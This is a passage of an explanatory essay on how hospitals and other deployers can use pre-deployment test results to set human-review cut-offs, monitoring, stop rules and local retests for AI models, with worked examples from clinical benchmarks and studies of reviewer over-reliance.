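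Publishing the test plan in advance would close some of these routes, but few testers do so. Reuel and colleagues looked at 635 benchmarks and found no record with a link to such a plan. Testing on a small set of cases that the developer has never seen is better protection. If a developer claims 98% accuracy on long records but the true figure is 82%, a hospital that tries 50 fresh cases has about a 99% chance of seeing at least four failures. If the true accuracy were 98%, that chance would be only 2%.

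The objection to disclosure is the hardest of the three to answer, because a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes its failures may lose business to one that didn't test. Disclosure can also create a security risk. If the insurer's supplier announced that the model makes mistakes on very long letters, some claimants would start writing them deliberately.

To limit the security risk of disclosing a weakness, the developer can give the deployer the full results under a confidentiality agreement and publish a version that names the weak condition without the examples that exploit it. The grid should show where the developer has withheld something. For high-risk systems, the developer will have little choice about informing deployers, because Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers known circumstances that reduce accuracy.

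The commercial problem arises if buyers take "not measured" to mean "probably fine", because developers then benefit from leaving cells empty. If buyers instead assume the model isn't ready for an untested condition, a developer gains nothing by avoiding the test, and one that tests and passes can sell to more customers.

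## How should the deployer of a high-stakes system use the report?

The hospital in the last example concluded that its model was ready for records of up to 40,000 tokens. The hospital still needs an oversight policy, a rule for which drafts a doctor will check. Such a policy matters most in a high-stakes system, where an error can seriously harm someone's health, rights, livelihood or safety.

*READY or Not*, by researchers at Scale AI, sets out a method for choosing such a policy. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) scores the model and its human reviewers together, because the patient receives their joint result.

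### From test results to a review rule

The method has five steps:

1. Define success for the job. It may mean only the right answer, or also that the model consulted the right records.
2. Run the model alone on representative cases. Record its stated confidence and whether it succeeded.
3. On half the cases, find the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target.
4. Freeze that policy.
5. Apply it to the other half. It qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability meets the target.

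The simplest policy is a cut-off. The deployer accepts results whose stated confidence is above it and sends the rest to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is how often those are right, and *h* is how often the reviewed cases end up right. The cost per case is the cost of running the model plus (1 − *c*) times the cost of a review.

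Testers can try any number of cut-offs on the same saved runs, because the model has finished before the policy takes effect. But if a person can step in halfway, for example to approve a payment, each policy needs its own runs, because the intervention changes what the model does next. If a policy fails the last step and the testers adjust it, they must test it again on new cases.

### Sixteen systems and one target

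Scale AI tried the method on *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of hospital audits built from real patients' records. In each of the 750 cases, an agent searches one patient's records to answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or conclude that the data are missing or the case is medically ambiguous.

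The researchers set a target of 76% and assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. They chose each cut-off on 375 cases, where it had to reach 81%. The extra five points guard against a cut-off that only looks good by luck. These are four of the 16 results:

| System | Right alone, first half | Cases reviewed | Reliability, second half | 95% lower bound | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
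| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5's policy accepted 70.4% of the cases, and about 83.7% of those were right, so its reliability was 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 85.6%.

GPT-5.4 was just as accurate on the first half but needed a third more review, because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its discrimination score was 0.60, against 0.68 for Sonnet 5. If reviewers had picked cases at random, they would have had to review about 48% of either system's cases to reach 81% accuracy. Using confidence to choose the cases therefore saved roughly 8 reviews per 100 cases for GPT-5.4, compared with roughly 19 for Sonnet 5.

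Including the cost of clinician review can change which model is cheaper. Chatrath and colleagues report average running costs of $0.73 per case for GPT-5.4 and $0.92 for Sonnet 5. If each clinician review cost $30, the average total per case would be $12.49 for GPT-5.4 and $9.80 for Sonnet 5.

Over all 750 cases, though, Sonnet 5 was right 73.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 71.1%, so the near-tie was partly an accident of how the cases were split. The difference in review also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. It would nearly disappear if they never made a mistake, with shares of 25.6% and 27.2%, but if they were right only 80% of the time, the shares would be 41.6% and 68.8%.

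### Why GLM-5.2 failed

GLM-5.2 needed the least review of the group and its estimated reliability was above the target, but its reliability on the 375 cases in the second half was about 76.2%. Its policy accepted 334 of those cases, and about 249 of them were right. The 76.2% assumes that 90% of the other 41 were also right.

But 249 out of 334 is a sample, so the true rate among accepted cases could be as low as about 70%, by the same kind of calculation as the earlier confidence bounds. That would lower the total to 72.5%. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to about 73.5%, because they see few of the cases.

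The cut-off had also benefited from luck. GLM-5.2 was right on its own in 75.7% of cases in the first half but only about 71.5% in the second. A margin of 7.5 points instead of five would have produced a policy that qualified, with 32% of cases reviewed. The researchers found this after seeing the results, so a hospital would have to test the new policy on fresh cases before using it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values, and no cut-off between them met the target. A hospital would have to pay for the model and still have a clinician review everything.

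A hospital that tests many systems and picks the cheapest one that qualifies should test that system again on new cases, because it may have qualified by luck.

A review policy can also be based on the type of verdict. The researchers tried sending every "missing data" or "ambiguous" verdict to a person, whatever the model's confidence. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but across all the targets it needed slightly less review on average than the confidence-based policy, 48.9% against 53.0%. The "missing data" and "ambiguous" verdicts were right only about half the time. If testing has already exposed a weak kind of case, such as the hospital's long records, a rule that sends those cases to a person may work as well as one based on the model's confidence.

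### How accurate are the reviewers?

The 90% figure for reviewer accuracy is the researchers' stated assumption. They also calculate the lowest accuracy at which each frozen policy would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital whose reviewers were right 75% of the time could use the Sonnet 5 policy but not the GPT-5.4 one.

The 90% figure is probably too high for the cases reviewers would see. In a study by Chatrath and colleagues, two clinicians who judged the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them. The study's answer key, which came mostly from three AI models, matched a clinician's verdict in 64 of 70 cases, but in only 18 of 24 where the models had disagreed. Low-confidence cases are probably more like those 24. A mismatch doesn't show who was wrong, but a reviewer can hardly be 90% reliable on questions where experts often disagree.

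Reviewers can also adopt the model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right after seeing the model's answer, and 23 from right to wrong.

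When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These are small numbers, but the gap is very large. Reviewers may be least likely to catch a wrong answer when a citation seems to support it.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A hospital can check this by giving its reviewers past cases with known answers, including some where the model was wrong. If reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the model's, every change is visible and a second person can look at those cases. This won't stop reviewers from changing their minds, since Chanda's physicians wrote down their answers first and still changed them.

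The reviewers' accuracy also needs a lower bound. If they get 45 of 50 test cases right, the 95% lower bound is about 80.1%, just short of what GPT-5.4's policy requires.

### What would 76% mean in a clinic?

At 76%, up to 24 audits in every 100 would reach the wrong conclusion. The researchers give no clinical reason for choosing that figure, and the best system scored 76.1% on all 750 cases without any review. The figure demonstrates the method, and I would not read it as a recommended standard.

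The audits review past care, so a wrong one doesn't directly change a patient's treatment. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a system that chose medicines. Even for audits, the right comparison is with what the clinic does now. If clinicians reviewed all 10,000 audits and were right 90% of the time, they would make 1,000 errors. Sonnet 5's policy would result in about 1,440 errors but require 7,040 fewer clinician reviews, or about 16 fewer reviews for each extra error. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error.

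A system could also meet an overall accuracy target while getting most audits of one kind wrong. Across the 16 systems, average accuracy ranged from 91.7% on audits of end-of-life care to 37.1% on audits that used a pneumonia severity score. The clinic therefore needs a target for each kind of audit. It also needs more than the 30 cases of each kind in this study, because even 30 correct answers out of 30 would only support a claim that accuracy is at least about 90%.

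The definition of success matters just as much. When success also required the agent to avoid forbidden shortcuts, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone, the review shares rose to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4, and from about 38% to 100% for two Gemini Flash models. The method also allows a separate limit on dangerous errors, but the study did not set one. The deployer of a high-stakes system should set that limit first.

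Finally, Chatrath and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases, so the results don't forecast accuracy on a real hospital's mix.

### The language and the file in use

A policy that qualifies in one language may be unsafe in another. *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, a small medical study, compared English with Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. It used 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, each written in both languages. In one, a patient who feels well after two months of tuberculosis treatment asks whether it is all right to stop. The treatment takes six months, and stopping early can produce drug-resistant disease.

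Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's national guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful. Five of the six models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer in compressed form, and their average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, a large model accessed through Google's Gemini service, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75, so the questions were answerable in Hausa. Two of the small models had extra medical training, which didn't help. Another small model sometimes answered in Swahili.

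The study has only 128 responses and includes only one large model, with some of its answers missing. The raters had no clinical training. They also disagreed about harm, so the share of harmful Hausa answers from the small models is 38% or 25%, depending on how the researchers settled those disagreements. Neither percentage is very reliable. The drop is more believable because it appeared in all five small models and for all three diseases.

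The study can't show that compression is to blame, because it never tested the same model both at full size and compressed, and the small models differ from the large one in many other ways. Better evidence on compression comes from Dutta and colleagues, who found that a compressed model can keep its accuracy while many of its individual answers change.

A clinic should test the compressed file it will install, using the language its patients speak. A small test can detect a severe collapse in safety. If a quarter of the model's answers were harmful, 20 independent questions would produce at least one harmful answer 99.7% of the time. Twenty harmless answers would still be far too few to show that the model is safe.

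### From pilot to production

Rabanser and colleagues advise organisations to set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety and to keep an agent in an isolated pilot until it meets them. They compare this to aviation, where a system needs certification before it enters service. They also advise raising the requirements as the agent's autonomy increases, since nobody catches an autonomous agent's errors before they take effect.

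They don't say what the thresholds should be, and they warn against treating good scores as sufficient grounds for deployment. A hospital might fill in the numbers like this:

| Stage | What happens to the model's draft | Invented requirement for entering the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Doctors write their own summary and compare | Results from the developer's report |
| Every draft reviewed | A doctor corrects and signs it | Severe failures below 2%, and reviewers who catch at least 90% of severe errors |
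| Some drafts unreviewed | It goes straight to the patient's own doctor | Severe failures below 0.1% |

The confidence bound must meet each requirement. To meet theirs, reviewers must catch all of 29 severe errors in a set of practice cases. The stage before the last requires about 150 cases without a severe failure, and the last requires about 3,000. Many hospitals could never collect that many and should stay at the second stage.

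The middle stage is less safe than it seems if reviewers stop reading carefully. Chanda and colleagues' results are a good reason not to relax the requirements for the model too far just because a doctor signs the draft.

### When does asking again help?

Some deployers may hope to need fewer reviewers by running each case several times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if each independent run is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of runs grows. Even if a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still be the most common one if the wrong answers are all different.

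Taking the majority answer from several runs amplifies the model's tendency, so it lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If a model has a 40% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority of five runs is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 runs is right only 15% of the time.

The deployer therefore needs to know how the errors are spread over the cases. Models A and B from the earlier example are the two extremes. Model C, also invented, is right 95% of the time on 80 of its 100 letters and 20% of the time on the other 20.

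| | One run | Majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, always fails the same 20 letters | 80% | 80% |
| Model B, fails at random | 80% | 94% |
| Model C, has 20 letters it usually gets wrong | 80% | 81% |

Model C costs five times as much to run this way and gains one point. On about a third of its bad letters, all five runs would agree on the wrong answer. A deployer can predict this if the readiness report lists how many tasks the model succeeded at in none of the runs, in one, in two and so on.

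Real models can behave much like C. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models worse on most problems in a hard science set. The researchers couldn't identify which problems to vote on from either the level of agreement or a measure of the model's uncertainty.

Agreement among a model's answers may be even less informative when the model reasons before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help.

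A second model that overrules a majority vote can correct wrong answers, but it can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the two separately. It found that a second model can improve a weaker one, but did not establish any advantage over using the better model alone.

Different models can also make the same mistake. In one of Chatrath and colleagues' cases, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection, so the correct answer was that data were missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems instead gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. A majority vote would have repeated the error, and a confidence cut-off might well have failed to catch it.

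Majority voting is the wrong way to catch omissions. If a model randomly leaves an allergy out of a third of its drafts, a majority of five drafts will still omit it 21% of the time. Software that kept every allergy found in any of the five would miss this one only 0.4% of the time. It would also keep any allergy the model made up in a single draft, so a doctor would have to check the list. Neither method can recover an allergy that the model leaves out of every draft.

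### The instructions a report should give

Suppose a second hospital wants to use the discharge-summary model on the strength of the first hospital's report. The report should tell it what to do:

| Decision | Invented instruction |
|---|---|
| When to refuse | No use for children, treatment advice, records over 40,000 tokens or records not in English |
| What to retest locally | 400 recent records from the hospital's own wards, with its own record system and doctors |
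| When a person must review | Every draft, with a second doctor for patients who have dangerous allergies |
| Which version to fix | Model M of 1 October 2026, prompt 7, the same host and tools, no automatic updates |
| What to monitor | 100 signed summaries a month, checked against the full record, and a weekly rerun of 50 fixed cases |
| When to stop | Three severe failures in a month's sample, an unexplained change in the rerun, or any error that seriously harms a patient |

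A deployer should also refuse to deploy a model when the results are undetermined, when no policy qualifies, or when the only qualifying policy is full review and the model saves no work. It should also refuse if nobody can recognise the model's dangerous cases in advance, unless a person can reliably check every output.

The local retest matters because the second hospital's notes, patients and reviewers will differ from the first's. If the retest results are clearly worse than the report's, the hospital should trust its own figures.

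With the version fixed, the hospital can tell what it has to redo after a later change. Under READY, it can recalculate its policy from saved results if only the target, the cost or the assumption about reviewers changes. If it changes the definition of success, it can rescore the old runs, provided they recorded everything the new definition needs. If the model, a tool or the patient population changes, it has to run the tests again. Permission to use the model should end when the provider retires the approved version. The weekly rerun is meant to catch unannounced changes.

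The monthly check covers signed summaries because those include the doctors' mistakes as well as the model's. If severe failures occur in 0.5% of summaries, a sample of 100 will contain three or more 1.4% of the time, so false alarms will be rare. If the rate rises to 5%, the sample will trigger a stop 88% of the time. The check would miss a rise to 2% in about two months out of three, so staff also need an easy way to report errors they notice.

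The report has to state the figure at which the hospital should stop using the system, because Article 26 of the EU's AI Act gives none. The hospital should name the person who can order the stop without waiting for a committee. It also needs enough staff time to write summaries by hand for as long as the investigation takes.
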